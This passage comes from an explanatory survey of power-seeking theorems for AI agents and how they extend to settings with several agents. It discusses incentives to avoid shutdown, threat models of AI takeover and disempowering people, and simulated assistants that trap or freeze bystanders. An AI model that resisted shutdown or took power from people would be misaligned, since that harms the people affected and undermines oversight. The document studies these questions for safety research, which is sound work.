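Another reader asked about chess and Go. A chess player with pieces in the centre of the board has a kind of power, which is the ability to respond to whatever the opponent does, always for the single goal of winning. Harris and Suo conceded that their definition isn't much use here. It could only represent a human playing a vastly superior AI, not a game between equals. They suspected that a simpler calculation would work better, in which one player moves at random and the other has a range of goals about which pieces end up on the board. They thought the positions with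 high POWER would then probably be those with many available moves.

Both exchanges stem from the assumption that the AI learns last and the human never learns again. Another reader thought this plausible in the long run but doubtful for the near future, and the reply was that the model is meant for the limiting case. People who live alongside an AI for years notice what it does and change their behaviour. The one-step calculation suggests that such changes could remove much of the measured opposition between short-sighted agents.

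### The code and what came of it

On 24 October 2022, Gladstone AI released POWERplay, the software behind the experiments. It estimates POWER for one agent in any small environment that a user defines, and for two agents under the frozen-policy scheme. It includes finished example runs, as well as commands that reproduce every figure in the articles. The company expected a graduate student with some programming experience to start repeating its experiments within an hour and to have new results within a week.

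Nobody appears to have published an independent replication or a new study that uses the code. LessWrong's *Power Seeking (AI)* page, an index of forum articles on the subject, lists the announcement with no comments. The commands for reproducing the figures make errors in the reported numbers easy to find, but they can't show whether the pattern holds under different assumptions.

To isolate competition for space, the model could make each agent's reward depend only on its own cell while still forbidding the agents to share one. Without blocking, the POWER correlation would then be zero, so any sizeable correlation would have to come from the agents getting in each other's way. Letting the human learn again after the AI has learned would show how much of the human's loss comes from having a fixed policy. In the maze, these changes would be most interesting to test in the dead-end corridor,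 where an AI rewarded only for its own position would have far less reason to keep the human inside, and a human who had learned about the AI could stay out.

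## Which single-agent results survive when other agents act?

The single-agent theorems apply to any Markov decision process that meets their conditions, including one with other agents in it. In the Pac-Man example from Turner and colleagues, ghosts hunt the player but count as part of the environment. This works because the ghosts' behavior may depend on where the player is, but not on which end state the player wants to reach.

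People and learning programs often react to one another's goals. When they do, the theorems can fail, and in some cases the branch with fewer options is better for most goals.

### When other agents are part of the environment

When the other players' policies are fixed, one player's problem is an ordinary Markov decision process. Every single-agent theorem then holds for that process, provided the process still has the symmetry the theorem requires.

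The other players may have memory, as long as it is finite. *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games* (2025) shows that against opponents who remember only the last K steps, a player needs to remember only K steps. The state then has to include what the opponents remember. For example, if a doorkeeper lets an agent through only if it knocked one step earlier, "at the door, having knocked" and "at the door, not having knocked" are different states. The theorems' counts cover reward functions made by shuffling rewards among all states, so they include some that reward the agent for having knocked. If the agent's possible goals depend only on its position, a valid shuffle has to keep the two versions of each position together.

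Learning is a bigger problem for single-agent results than memory. Garrido-Merchán warns that treating other agents as part of the environment is correct when their policies are frozen but incorrect when everyone is learning at once. A related problem remains even after learning has stopped. *Paths to Equilibrium in Games* (2024) states that one player's decision process depends on the other players' policies. A power-seeking theorem compares what is optimal for many reward functions, and it requires the decision process to be the same for all of them. If the other agents would have learned different policies against an agent with a different reward function, the process changes with the reward function, and the theorem no longer applies to the comparison.

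The other agents' policies therefore have to be fixed and independent of the agent's goal. This is roughly true for a small trader in a large market, because nobody adjusts to what one small trader wants. It is also roughly true for the AI in the gridworld experiments when its goal is unrelated to the human's, because the human settles on a policy before the AI starts to learn.

### A second agent at the fork

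Take the fork where left leads to end state A and right leads to a choice between B and C. Without anyone else, four of the six ways to assign three different rewards favour right. Now add a second agent who can close off end states on the right:

| Second agent | Orderings that favour right | First agent's POWER after going right |
|---|---|---|
| absent | 4 of 6 | 2/3 |
| always closes C | 3 of 6 | 1/2 |
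| closes whichever of B and C the first agent prefers | 2 of 6 | 1/3 |

The last column assumes independent rewards, uniform between 0 and 1. The first agent's POWER after going left is 1/2 in every case.

An agent that always closes C is part of the environment, so the theorem still applies, but going right then leads to only one end state and has no advantage over going left. The formal statement still holds because "most" in these theorems includes an even split, but there is no longer a tendency to favor going right. In the third case, the first agent gets the worse of B and C, so going right is better only when A has the lowest reward of the three, which makes the theorem's conclusion false.

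Other agents can undermine the theorems if their behavior breaks the symmetry that the proofs need, or if they respond to the goal itself.

### When others break the symmetry

Turner and colleagues warn that irregular randomness in an environment can make their symmetry condition hard to satisfy, and other agents are a common source of it. Suppose the second agent wanders about on the right and sometimes bumps into the first. One time in ten, an agent heading for B ends up in C, or the reverse. Nobody disturbs the route to A. With rewards of 1, 2 and 3, four orderings still favour right. With rewards of 0, 9.5 and 10, four favour left:

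| Reward of A | Rewards of B and C | Value of left | Value of right | Better branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5 and 10 | 0 | 9.95 | right |
| 9.5 | 0 and 10 | 9.5 | 9 | left |
| 10 | 0 and 9.5 | 10 | 8.55 | left |

Each row covers two orderings. Some set of rewards gives this result however rarely the second agent bumps into the first, because the middle reward can be arbitrarily close to the top one. The theorem covers every possible set of rewards, so even a tiny disturbance makes it false. Yet the overall tendency hardly changes if the rewards are independent and uniform: right is best with probability 0.63, compared with 0.67 without the disturbance. When the symmetry fails, the probability has to be recalculated, but it may be nearly the same.

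The shutdown theorem is just as easy to disrupt, because it requires that the agent could settle somewhere other than the shutdown state. Suppose an operator has a 1% chance of permanently switching the agent off at every step, whatever the agent does. The agent will eventually be off under any policy, so every policy has the same long-run average reward. If the agent maximizes only that average, it has no reason to avoid shutdown.

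A machine that discounts the future still has a reason to postpone being shut down. Let A stand for being off, and B and C for two ways of running until the operator intervenes. Running is better whenever B or C has a higher reward than A, which is true in four of the six possible orderings of the three rewards, the same number as without the operator.

### When others respond to the goal

How much a goal-reading opponent matters depends on how many options it can close. If right has n end states and the second agent closes the k that the first agent likes best, right is the better branch in a fraction

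(n − k)/(n + 1)

of the orderings. With 20 end states and one closure, this is 19/21, compared with 20/21 when there is no opponent. But if the second agent can close all but the worst, it is 1/21, and each further end state makes the branch less attractive. The same additions that would strengthen the single-agent result then strengthen its opposite.

The second agent does this damage only if it knows the goal, and merely watching the first agent isn't enough. Suppose right leads to a hall with two doors, and the second agent locks whichever door the first walks towards. A first agent that wants B can walk towards C, wait for that door to lock, and then take B. The second agent's rule depends only on movements, so the rule is part of the environment, and a first agent that understands it keeps both options. (This stops working if the second agent learns to expect the bluff, because its policy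 is then no longer fixed.)

An opponent who knows the first agent's goal may still leave the count unchanged. If it can close any one of the three end states, including A, and always closes the first agent's favourite, the first agent gets its second choice, which is on the right in four of the six orderings. The opponent makes the first agent worse off but doesn't make right less attractive than left, because it treats every end state the same way.

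### Chicken and the value of having fewer options

In a Markov decision process an extra option can never lower the optimal value, because the agent can ignore it. In a game, the other players may act differently because the option exists. The two drivers in the game of Chicken are the usual example:

| | Other swerves | Other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Go straight | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

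Let p be the probability that the other driver swerves. Swerving is worth −(1 − p), and going straight is worth p − 10(1 − p). These are equal at p = 0.9, so in the equilibrium where both drivers randomise, each swerves nine times in ten and expects −0.1.

Now suppose one driver visibly cannot swerve. The other has to choose between −1 and −10, and swerves. The driver with fewer options gets 1. (The game also has two equilibria in which one driver always swerves and the other never does. A driver who was already getting 1 gains nothing by losing the ability to swerve.)

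Losing the ability to swerve helps a driver only if the other driver knows about it. If the other driver doesn't know and still swerves nine times in ten, the driver who can only go straight expects −0.1, as before. If both drivers lose the ability to swerve, both get −10.

Under Stavrianos's definition, a driver with both options has at least as much POWER as a driver with only one, against any given strategy of the other driver. The gain from losing an option therefore comes entirely from the change in the other driver's strategy.

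Chicken also gives each driver only one goal, while POWER averages over many. Suppose one driver, Row, has rewards for the four outcomes that are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and only Row knows them. The other driver, Column, has the payoffs in the table. As far as Column can tell, Row is equally likely to swerve or go straight. Column therefore expects −0.5 from swerving and −4.5 from going straight, so Column swerves. Row can then choose the better of two outcomes, for an average reward of 2/3. If Row visibly can't swerve, Column still swerves, but Row has only one possible outcome and averages 1/2. Losing the option to swerve therefore lowers Row's average reward across goals, even though it helps a driver who has the usual Chicken payoffs.

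In discussing the game of Chicken, Turner suggested that some ways of making decisions may be especially good at coming first in "logical time", meaning that other agents treat the decision as settled and adapt to it, even if nobody has acted yet.

A used-car buyer who commits to a maximum price restricts the seller's options but gives up some of their own. Harris said that whether this is worthwhile depends on the context, but saw instrumental value in keeping the option to commit.

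The single-agent theory supports Harris on this point. Suppose the other driver follows a fixed rule and always swerves after seeing a steering wheel fly out of the window, but otherwise swerves nine times in ten. Tearing off the wheel is then just another action in an ordinary decision process. A driver who still has the wheel can reach every situation that a driver without one can, and more, so a sufficiently patient driver has at least as much POWER before tearing it off as afterwards. The argument fails if the other driver might commit first, because waiting then carries a risk that depends on what the other driver is planning.

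### Retargetable groups

The theorems so far assume optimal agents, which poorly describes a group of people or programs still learning. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a condition general enough to cover groups.

They consider any procedure that takes a parameter θ, usually a reward function, and produces each outcome with some probability. At the fork, let f(left | θ) and f(right | θ) be the probabilities of ending up on each side. The procedure is retargetable from left to right if a single permutation φ turns every parameter that favours left into one that favours right:

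f(left | θ) > f(right | θ) implies f(left | φθ) < f(right | φθ)

By the same pairing argument, at least as many parameters in every orbit then favour right as favour left. If n permutations each turn left-favouring parameters into right-favouring ones, and no two produce the same parameter, at least n times as many favour right as left. The permuted parameters must also be ones that could occur. For the doorkeeper, this excludes reward functions about knocking if the agent's goals concern only its position.

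Many imperfect decision-makers qualify. In one of Turner and Tadepalli's examples, Pac-Man can end up with the ghost, a cherry or an apple, and the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. An optimal player ends up with a fruit in four of the six orderings, as does a player who picks the worst outcome. A player who only tends towards better outcomes is more likely to end up with a fruit than with the ghost in four orderings. A satisficer, who picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3, always ends up with a fruit in two orderings and is equally likely to end up with a fruit or the ghost in the other four.

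A procedure that always picks the ghost is not retargetable, and neither is a learning program that can't find the alternatives. In Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with treasure spread over many rooms, an early program called DQN never learned to leave the first room, so rearranging the rewards could not send it to another. Turner and Tadepalli therefore expect better learning algorithms to be more retargetable.

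This theorem does not require a single agent to produce the outcome. θ can be one agent's reward function, while f gives the probability that a whole group ends up on one side after all its members have finished learning. Applying the theorem would require checking that the permutation still moves the outcome from left to right after the other agents react to the changed reward function.

Turner and Tadepalli's shortcut for such checks doesn't work here. They prove that a larger set of options is favored under any decision procedure that depends only on the expected utility of the available options, provided that permuting the rewards leaves the full set of options unchanged. When other agents respond to the agent's goal, permuting the rewards also changes which options the agent has.

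In the fork, if the second agent closes whichever of B and C the first prefers, right is better only when A has the lowest reward. This is true of two orderings. In either one, swapping A's reward with B's or with C's makes left better, and the four resulting orderings are all different. The procedure is therefore retargetable from right to left by two permutations. The theorem still holds, but it now implies that at least twice as many orderings favour left, the branch with fewer options, as favour right.

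The original conclusion still holds if swapping the agent's rewards for A and B always swaps the group's chances of ending in A and B. If the group was more likely to end in A than on the right, then after the swap it is more likely to end in B than in A, and so more likely to end on the right than in A. This condition holds for an opponent who closes the agent's favourite end state, wherever it is, but not for one who can only close doors on the right.

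Other agents' preferences can also violate the condition. For shutdown, the condition requires that swapping the AI's rewards for being off and for some other state also swaps the group's chances of reaching those two states. But people usually care whether an AI is running, and they may react differently to an AI that wants to keep running than to one that doesn't mind being off. The condition is therefore least plausible for shutdown, the case that matters most to people who worry about AI.

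Learning can make the condition fail even when no agent is hostile. Garrido-Merchán notes that noisy independent learners tend to settle on the equilibrium that is safer if the other agent makes mistakes, even when another equilibrium is better for everyone. In the stag hunt, this means both hunt hare. Suppose we swap one hunter's rewards for "both hunt stag" and "both hunt hare", making them worth 3 and 4 respectively. That hunter now has even less reason to hunt stag, so both still hunt hare despite the swap.

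Turner and Tadepalli don't yet see how to apply their theorem to partially observable decision processes with infinitely many states. An agent may face such a process whenever other agents have information it lacks and unlimited memory.

### Power without a complete ranking

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) uses a finite decision tree instead of a Markov decision process. Some branches depend on the agent's choices and others on chance, and each path ends in one of at least three possible outcomes. At each point, the agent has a set of available lotteries, which are all the probability distributions over outcomes that it could bring about. A position with a larger set is more powerful.

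Tarsney supposes that the agent maximises expected utility, and that its utility function is random in a weak sense. Swapping the utilities of two outcomes must not make a utility function more or less likely, no range of utility functions is ruled out in advance, and the agent almost certainly cares about something. Tarsney then proves different results for different meanings of "larger":

- If one set contains all of another and more, the agent is more likely than not to choose the larger set. (It tosses a coin when it is indifferent.)
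- If the larger set also extends beyond the smaller in every direction, the agent chooses it with probability 1. A general resource such as money might have this effect, because it improves the agent's chances whatever it wants.
- If the larger set contains only a relabelled copy of the smaller, the agent is at least as likely to choose the larger set, but not necessarily more likely.
- If the relabelled copy lies strictly inside the larger set, the agent is more likely than not to choose the larger set, though it won't always do so.

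Many pairs of positions fit none of these descriptions, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking could cover them. The proof uses two positions, which can be illustrated as offices in an organisation that chooses its leader by lot from three candidates. The holder of the first office may remove one candidate, leaving the other two with equal chances. The holder of the second may give one candidate three of the five tickets, leaving one for each of the others.

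Someone who thinks two candidates are perfect and one is terrible prefers to strike one off, which guarantees a good leader instead of giving a 4/5 chance of one, but someone who thinks only one candidate is any good prefers the extra tickets, which raise that candidate's chance from 1/2 to 3/5. The first office is better for anyone who places their middle candidate more than a third of the way up from the worst to the best, so which office most agents would choose depends on how highly they tend to rate that candidate. If utilities are independent and uniform, two-thirds of agents prefer the first office, but the idea of power gives no reason to assume that distribution.

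Other agents can appear in these trees only as fixed features or as chance events with fixed probabilities. Tarsney's results, like those of Turner and colleagues, therefore apply only when the available lotteries don't depend on what the agent wants. An agent choosing between a few options that nobody will contest and many that somebody will cannot compare the two positions by counting options.

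Tarsney also expects the results to predict less in a world with many powerful agents. Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is at least as good as any other position for every utility function. An AI with a realistic chance of getting close to it would usually have reason to try, unless it already had excellent prospects or would have to give up a great deal in the attempt. But if even the strongest agents have no realistic chance of getting close to absolute power, and pursuing power is risky and rules out things like a quiet private life, most real choices will be between positions that the theorems don't rank.

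An agent's power can also consist entirely in other people's willingness to give way. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all want mushrooms and green peppers, but each would accept any other topping someone suggested. Because the others would give way, each friend has absolute power over the pizza. Power is abundant here rather than scarce, but if two friends insisted on different pizzas, they couldn't both succeed.

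### From keeping options to taking them from others

Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of any other agents in the environment. Thorstad objects that they give no extended argument for this. The theorems are about an agent that keeps its own options open and avoids shutdown, and they don't show that the agent would harm anyone to do so.

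Thorstad doubts that it is easy to show that an agent with a tendency to preserve its options would disempower people. Drawing on work by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, Thorstad points out that disempowering people might remove options, because it would leave fewer agents to interact with. Such an agent also need not make its options as secure as possible, so it might have no reason to remove everyone who could one day interfere.

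The fork can represent both sides of this disagreement. Going left now means disabling the second agent and settling for A, which the first agent can reach alone. Going right means leaving the second agent in place, with B and C available as long as it cooperates. If the second agent helps or takes no notice, four of the six orderings favour leaving it alone. If it closes whichever of B and C the first agent prefers, four favour disabling it. Whether most goals favour disabling another agent therefore depends on what that agent would otherwise do, which the single-agent theorems don't cover. The incentive to disable others is strongest when they can recognise what an agent wants and stop it.

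Thorstad also notes that agents have several goals at once. Money would help most people with many of their goals, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. But if rewards are independent and identically distributed across states, an agent is as likely to prefer a state in which somebody has been harmed as a similar state in which nobody has. That assumption may be reasonable if we know nothing about an agent's goals, but it is hard to defend for an AI whose developers have tried to make it considerate.

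Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they "do not yet formally understand" whether, when or why POWER-seeking policies tend to disempower other agents.

### What carries over

Nobody appears to have published a theorem extending the permutation results to stochastic games in which the other players adapt, despite plans to extend POWER to games played over time. A proof would need a symmetry of the whole game, including the other players' rewards and how the players choose among multiple equilibria.

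| Result | When it carries over | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| One player's problem is a Markov decision process (Garrido-Merchán) | The others follow fixed policies with finite memory | The others are still learning |
| A state with more options has at least as much POWER for most reward functions (Turner and colleagues) | The others behave the same way whatever the agent's goal, and the swap of states still works | Uneven disturbances, or opponents who respond to the goal |
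| Most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown, for agents that care only about long-run average reward (Turner and colleagues) | The others' policies don't depend on the goal, and the agent can settle somewhere other than shutdown | An operator who may switch the agent off at any time, whatever it does |
| An extra option never lowers the best achievable value | The others don't change their behavior because of it | Games such as Chicken, where visibly lacking an option changes what others do |
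| Retargetable procedures favour the larger set of outcomes (Turner and Tadepalli) | The permutation still moves the outcome after everyone has reacted | Others who treat the outcomes unevenly, which can reverse the result |
| Random agents tend to choose larger sets of lotteries (Tarsney) | The available lotteries don't depend on the agent's goal | Opponents who respond to the goal; many positions also have no ranking |

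## Does an AI's gain in power have to be people's loss?

An AI that gains power may take it from people, but it may also leave people as powerful as before and simply get ahead of them. Suppose a person and an AI each choose among end states with independent uniform rewards, so an agent with n of them has a POWER of n/(n+1). Neither agent cares where the other ends up, and both start with two end states:

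| What the AI does | AI's POWER | Person's POWER |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| finds seven new end states that only it can reach | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| finds those seven, and another that only the person can reach | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| takes one of the person's end states for itself | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| closes one of the person's end states by accident | 0.67 | 0.50 |

The person falls behind the AI in every row except the first, but loses power only in the last two. In the third row, the person gains power and still falls behind. In the last row, the person loses power even though the AI gains none.

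Power-scarcity would tie the person's loss to the AI's gain, but the proof covers only players with opposed goals.

A relative loss can turn into an absolute one when people and AIs want the same thing. If a person has $100,000 and land goes to the highest bidder, an AI that becomes rich by harmless means can still outbid the person, who keeps the $100,000 but can buy less with it.

### What has to be true for people to lose power

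Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, assumes that AIs will gain a lot of power and asks what else must hold for people to lose theirs. Bales rejects the argument that whenever somebody gains power somebody else loses it, because it confuses power over people with power to do things. Power over people is the ability to make them do what they otherwise wouldn't, so somebody is always subject to it. But one person can gain power to do things without anyone else losing anything. For example, a researcher who cures cancer may become rich, and the patients can do more as well. The usual argument that AIs will seek power is about the power to do things, which is also what POWER measures, so it doesn't follow that people must lose power.

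Bales distinguishes several ways in which they might:

- Domination means that AIs have illegitimate power over people. A basketball coach has power over the players without dominating them, if they have agreed to the arrangement and it serves them.
- Incapacitation means that people lose the ability to build good lives, for example because they can't get food or shelter.
- Disenfranchisement means that humanity loses its influence over how civilisation develops.

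Incapacitation is an absolute loss of power, but when people are disenfranchised, their loss can be almost entirely relative to what AIs gain. In one of Bales's scenarios, people keep most of Earth's resources and run a flourishing society there, while AIs build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. People might have as much power over their own lives as they do now, but they would have no say in most of what happens. Bales leaves open whether this counts as disempowerment, because the answer depends partly on whether it would be bad.

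An AI might seek power over people to use their labour, or to stop them from switching it off or building a rival. Both reasons apply only if the AI is strong enough to overpower people but weak enough to need their work or be vulnerable to their interference, a range Bales calls a Goldilocks zone. The argument is simplest if force works better than trade, but force is risky for the AI because people would fight back with the help of any AIs they still controlled.

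Competition for resources doesn't require a Goldilocks zone. An AI that takes land, energy or money can leave people without enough, even if it never gives anyone an order. How much it takes depends on its goal. A trading system that has to give advice within the next minute needs very little, while one whose goal is to make as much money as possible, with no time limit, can always use more. Bales calls the second kind of goal "broadly-scoped" and considers it an open question whether AIs will have such goals.

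Bales ends with ten claims that matter to the case for radical disempowerment, covering AIs' goals, abilities and numbers, and the circumstances in which they seek power. Not all ten have to be true, and even all ten together wouldn't make disempowerment certain. Bales considers the existing arguments for these claims speculative and is sceptical of takeover. The power-seeking theorems support only one of the ten, that AIs' goals will give them reasons to seek power. Another is that AIs will seek power in situations where doing so takes power from others, and no theorem about a single agent can establish that.

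Bales sets aside the case of many AIs with modest goals whose actions add up. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes a similar process, arguing that people could lose their influence without any coordinated power-seeking by AIs, because machines would outcompete them in work, decision making, art and companionship. A forum reply, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that economic power may become concentrated, but predicts that it will end up with some people rather than AIs. If people still have most of the money, it argues, they will also decide what culture AIs produce, because they are the customers.

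It also matters whether people can regain the power they lose. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts surviving people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic means of getting it back. People often delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the rules, so having little influence at one moment doesn't necessarily mean they are permanently disempowered.

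### Power over a teammate

Agents can gain power over one another even when they share every goal. Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, study teams of programs in which one failure or betrayal could ruin everyone's results. They define agent j's power over agent i as the damage that j could do with a single action:

power of j over i = (i's expected reward if j acts as usual) − (i's expected reward if j takes the action that is worst for i)

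Both terms include future rewards, and j returns to its usual policy after the one bad action. If all of j's actions are equally bad for i, then j has no power over i, because j's choice makes no difference to i.

Li and Dennis illustrate this with what they call the Attack-Defense game:

| | Other plays X | Other plays Y | Other plays Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play X | 3, 3 | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Play Y | 2, 3 | 2, 2 | 2, 0 |
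| Play Z | 0, 0 | 0, 2 | 0, 0 |

If both players choose X, each gets 3, but either could reduce the other to 0 by switching to Z, so each has a power of 3 over the other. If both choose Y, each gets only 2, but neither can hurt the other, so neither has any power over the other. The total amount of power over people therefore isn't fixed, even though, as Bales says, somebody is always subject to it.

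Despite this difference, each player has a POWER of 3 in both cases under Stavrianos's definition, because X is the best response to either X or Y and yields 3 either way.

To limit such exposure, Li and Dennis have each agent maximise its task reward minus λ times the power that its teammates hold over it. (With several teammates, they use the average.) In the game above, X is then worth 3 − 3λ and Y is worth 2, so an agent should choose Y if λ is above 1/3. A larger version of the game has more levels of caution:

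| Move | Reward normally | Reward if attacked | Other player's power | Best when λ is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | −2 | 5 | below 0.2 |
| B | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| C | 2 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.4 to 0.67 |
| D | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 to 1 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 0 | above 1 |

The penalty has to apply in every state the agents could reach. If it applied only at the start, an agent whose teammate had just betrayed it would have no further reason to be careful, and might trust the teammate more than before.

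This requirement creates a problem for the paper's main theorem. Li and Dennis state that, for any λ, there are policies under which every agent strikes the best balance from every state, given what the others do. Their proof supports a weaker result, that each agent's current action can be the best one given how everybody will act later. The stronger result can fail. Suppose λ = 1/2, and two agents normally stop and collect 5 each, but one of them could start the Attack-Defense game instead. Once the game has begun, the other agent should play Y, which is worth 2, rather than X, which is worth 1.5. But before the game begins, that agent would rather plan to play X, so no policy is best at both points. Playing X would give it 3 instead of 2 after a betrayal, so its teammate would have less power over it.

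Li and Dennis train agents in two ways. Sample Based Power Regularization (SBPR) adds sabotage to training by having an adversary choose the teammate's action with probability λ at each step. Power Regularization via Intrinsic Motivation (PRIM) calculates at each step how much harm sabotage would do and subtracts λ times that amount from the agent's reward. PRIM gives a steadier signal, but it needs a simulator that can go back and try a different action.

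The main test is a version of the cooking game Overcooked with two cooks, one of whom can reach only onions and the other only tomatoes. Each soup needs three ingredients of the same kind, and ingredients can't be taken back out of a pot. A shared pot is nearby, and each cook has a private pot further away. In 105 steps, the cooks can make 7 soups if they run an assembly line at the shared pot and 8 if each uses a private pot. They can make 9 if one uses the shared pot and the other a private one, but the cook using the private pot then passes the shared pot on the way and could spoil the other's soup with a single wrong ingredient.

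With λ = 0.25, the averages over five training runs were:

| Training | Task reward | Power over first cook | Power over second cook |
|---|---|---|---|
| task reward only | 104.9 | 217.1 | 203.8 |
| SBPR | 94.2 | 118.4 | 71.1 |
| PRIM | 94.4 | 86.0 | 76.6 |

PRIM reduced the reward by 10% and each cook's power over the other by about 60%. The power figures can exceed the total reward because they sum the damage from a separate act of sabotage at every step.

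In a second version, the ingredients are chemicals, and a wrong mixture causes an explosion with a penalty of 100,000. With λ at 0.0001, agents trained with PRIM scored 94.2 on the task, and their power over each other was 138 and 132. Agents trained only on the task scored 104.7, with power averaging about 140,000 and 242,000. SBPR did little better, with a task score of 105.0 and power of about 297,000 and 78,000. At that λ, sabotage happens in only about one training run in a hundred, so the agents rarely encounter the sabotage they are supposed to guard against.

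The cooks share a single reward, so they have no conflict of interest. Their power over each other comes from dividing the labour efficiently, and reducing that power means making somewhat less soup. An AI could gain power over people in the same way, by becoming the part of a process that everything else depends on, while leaving people better off in every respect except that they are more vulnerable to it. These experiments probably understate that vulnerability, because the definition allows only one bad action at a time, and a teammate that turned permanently hostile could do far more harm.

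### Helping one person at another's expense

People can also lose power to other people through an AI that gains none itself. In *When Empowerment Disempowers*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) trained simulated assistants to increase one person's influence over their surroundings and measured the effect on a bystander. A revised version of the paper, *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, adds a formal theory and many more environments.

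Both versions measure influence by effective empowerment, which is how much information a person's actions carry about what happens afterwards. For person i in state s, looking H steps ahead, it is

E(s; π_A) = I(A; S_H | S_0 = s)

Here π_A is the assistant's policy, A is the person's sequence of actions over those H steps, S_H is the resulting state, and I is mutual information, measured in bits. Suppose a bystander picks one of four exits at random and each leads somewhere different. The choice determines the outcome, so effective empowerment is 2 bits. If the assistant blocks two of the exits and the bystander stays put after trying either one, effective empowerment falls to 1.5 bits.

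Yang and colleagues add up this quantity over an episode, with later steps discounted. An assistant disempowers the bystander if the total is lower than it would have been with a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. The loss is absolute, but it is measured against this chosen alternative, not the bystander's position before the assistant arrived. A helpful reference can therefore make an assistant that does little harm look bad, and a clumsy reference can make a harmful assistant look good.

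The theorem concerns actions that increase the user's empowerment and reduce the bystander's, compared with what the reference assistant would achieve from the same state. Suppose the trained assistant takes such actions more often than the reference assistant does, by a total weight of η. Suppose also that each one reduces the bystander's empowerment by at least δ, and that the bystander gains at most ε from everything else. Then the bystander loses empowerment overall if ηδ is greater than ε.

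As stated, the theorem counts some losses more than once. Imagine a reference assistant that leaves the bystander locked in a cupboard, where nothing they do has any effect. The trained assistant lets them out into a hall but then keeps getting in their way to make room for the user. The bystander has 0.5 bits of empowerment per step in the hall, but would have 1 bit there with the reference assistant. With a discount factor of 0.9, leaving the cupboard is worth 4.5 to the bystander. But the definition counts a loss of 5 at each step in the hall, because it includes the losses from all later steps. The steps in the hall have a total weight of 9, so the counted losses add up to 45. This exceeds 4.5, so the theorem's condition holds even though the bystander is better off than with the reference assistant. Counting each step's loss only once repairs the result, but leaves little more than the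 claim that a bystander whose losses exceed their gains loses overall.

Yang and colleagues built Disempower-Grid, a set of small grid worlds with a user, a bystander, an assistant, walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each walk to a goal, earn 1 point and receive a new goal elsewhere. Neither can pass through a box. Some assistants have a body and can push or pull the boxes next to them, while others have no body and can move any box. In some versions, the assistant can also freeze a person for a few steps. An assistant trained to increase the user's empowerment has no information about either person's goal.

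The first version of the paper describes hand-designed examples. In one, the user started trapped in a corner, and the assistant could push and pull boxes. It freed the user by pushing a box that then blocked the bystander's way out of a hallway, and it never pulled the box back. It could have helped the user just as much by stepping aside. An assistant that could only push boxes helped the user less but disempowered the bystander about as much. In another, the assistant could freeze the bystander, and it did so more and more during training, although its only objective was the user's empowerment.

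Yang and colleagues then made 110 versions of the push-and-pull example by varying the positions of the goals and of a key that people had to collect first. The bystander lost empowerment in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway and the assistant couldn't block it with the box. The loss came from a narrow passage that the assistant could close, not from a conflict between the two people's goals, since it occurred whether their goals were the same or different.

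In the revised paper, a program generates the layouts. The assistant disempowered the bystander in 27% to 96% of them, depending on its objective and abilities. The rate varied greatly between objectives on the same layouts. More capable assistants did not always disempower the bystander more often, which suggests that, with the right objective, a more capable assistant could help the user while doing less harm.

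These percentages don't estimate how often real assistants would do this, because the program deliberately places the user where boxes can trap them and keeps the other boxes off the bystander's shortest path. Moving boxes can therefore help the user a lot and greatly harm the bystander.

One remedy is to have the assistant maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in the 106 layouts where the bystander had lost out. The bystander's empowerment rose in about half of them, to an average of 2% above its level with an assistant that acted at random, and did not change significantly in the rest. The bystander also earned more reward, but the user earned significantly less than with an assistant that served only the user. In the paper's detailed example, both people still did better than with a random assistant.

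The researchers had expected this remedy to fail, and in their first version they treated the user's loss as a serious drawback. In the revised version, they are more open to the idea that an assistant should accept such a loss to protect other people. Which view is right depends on what people want from an assistant, which can't be determined from the experiments. The remedy also has a practical problem when there are many bystanders, because the assistant would need to know what each of them can do.

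### Options people have and options they use

Turner and colleagues cite earlier work in which an agent that minimised a person's empowerment behaved like an enemy and one that maximised it was helpful. That work used the original form of empowerment, which takes the maximum over all the ways the person could act. Effective empowerment uses how the person actually acts, so it can differ greatly from the options they have.

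Suppose four doors lead to four rooms with independent uniform rewards:

| Situation | Effective empowerment | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| four open doors, person always takes the first | 0 bits | 0.80 |
| four open doors, person picks at random | 2 bits | 0.80 |
| only the first door is open, person takes it | 0 bits | 0.50 |

A person whose actions are wholly predictable has no effective empowerment, however many options they have, because their actions give an observer no new information. An assistant could lock the three unused doors without reducing this person's effective empowerment, although their POWER would fall from 0.80 to 0.50.

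This matters because people who know what they want are often predictable. A person who wants their coat and knows which of four rooms it is in will go straight there. If an assistant removes the signs from the doors and the person has to guess, effective empowerment rises from 0 to 2 bits, but the chance of finding the coat on the first try falls from 100% to 25%.

Effective empowerment can also overstate people's influence. Suppose an assistant moves left or right at random, and a bystander always steps the other way to avoid it. The bystander's step reveals where the assistant is, so it carries one bit of information about the resulting state, even though the assistant's random move determined both the step and the state.

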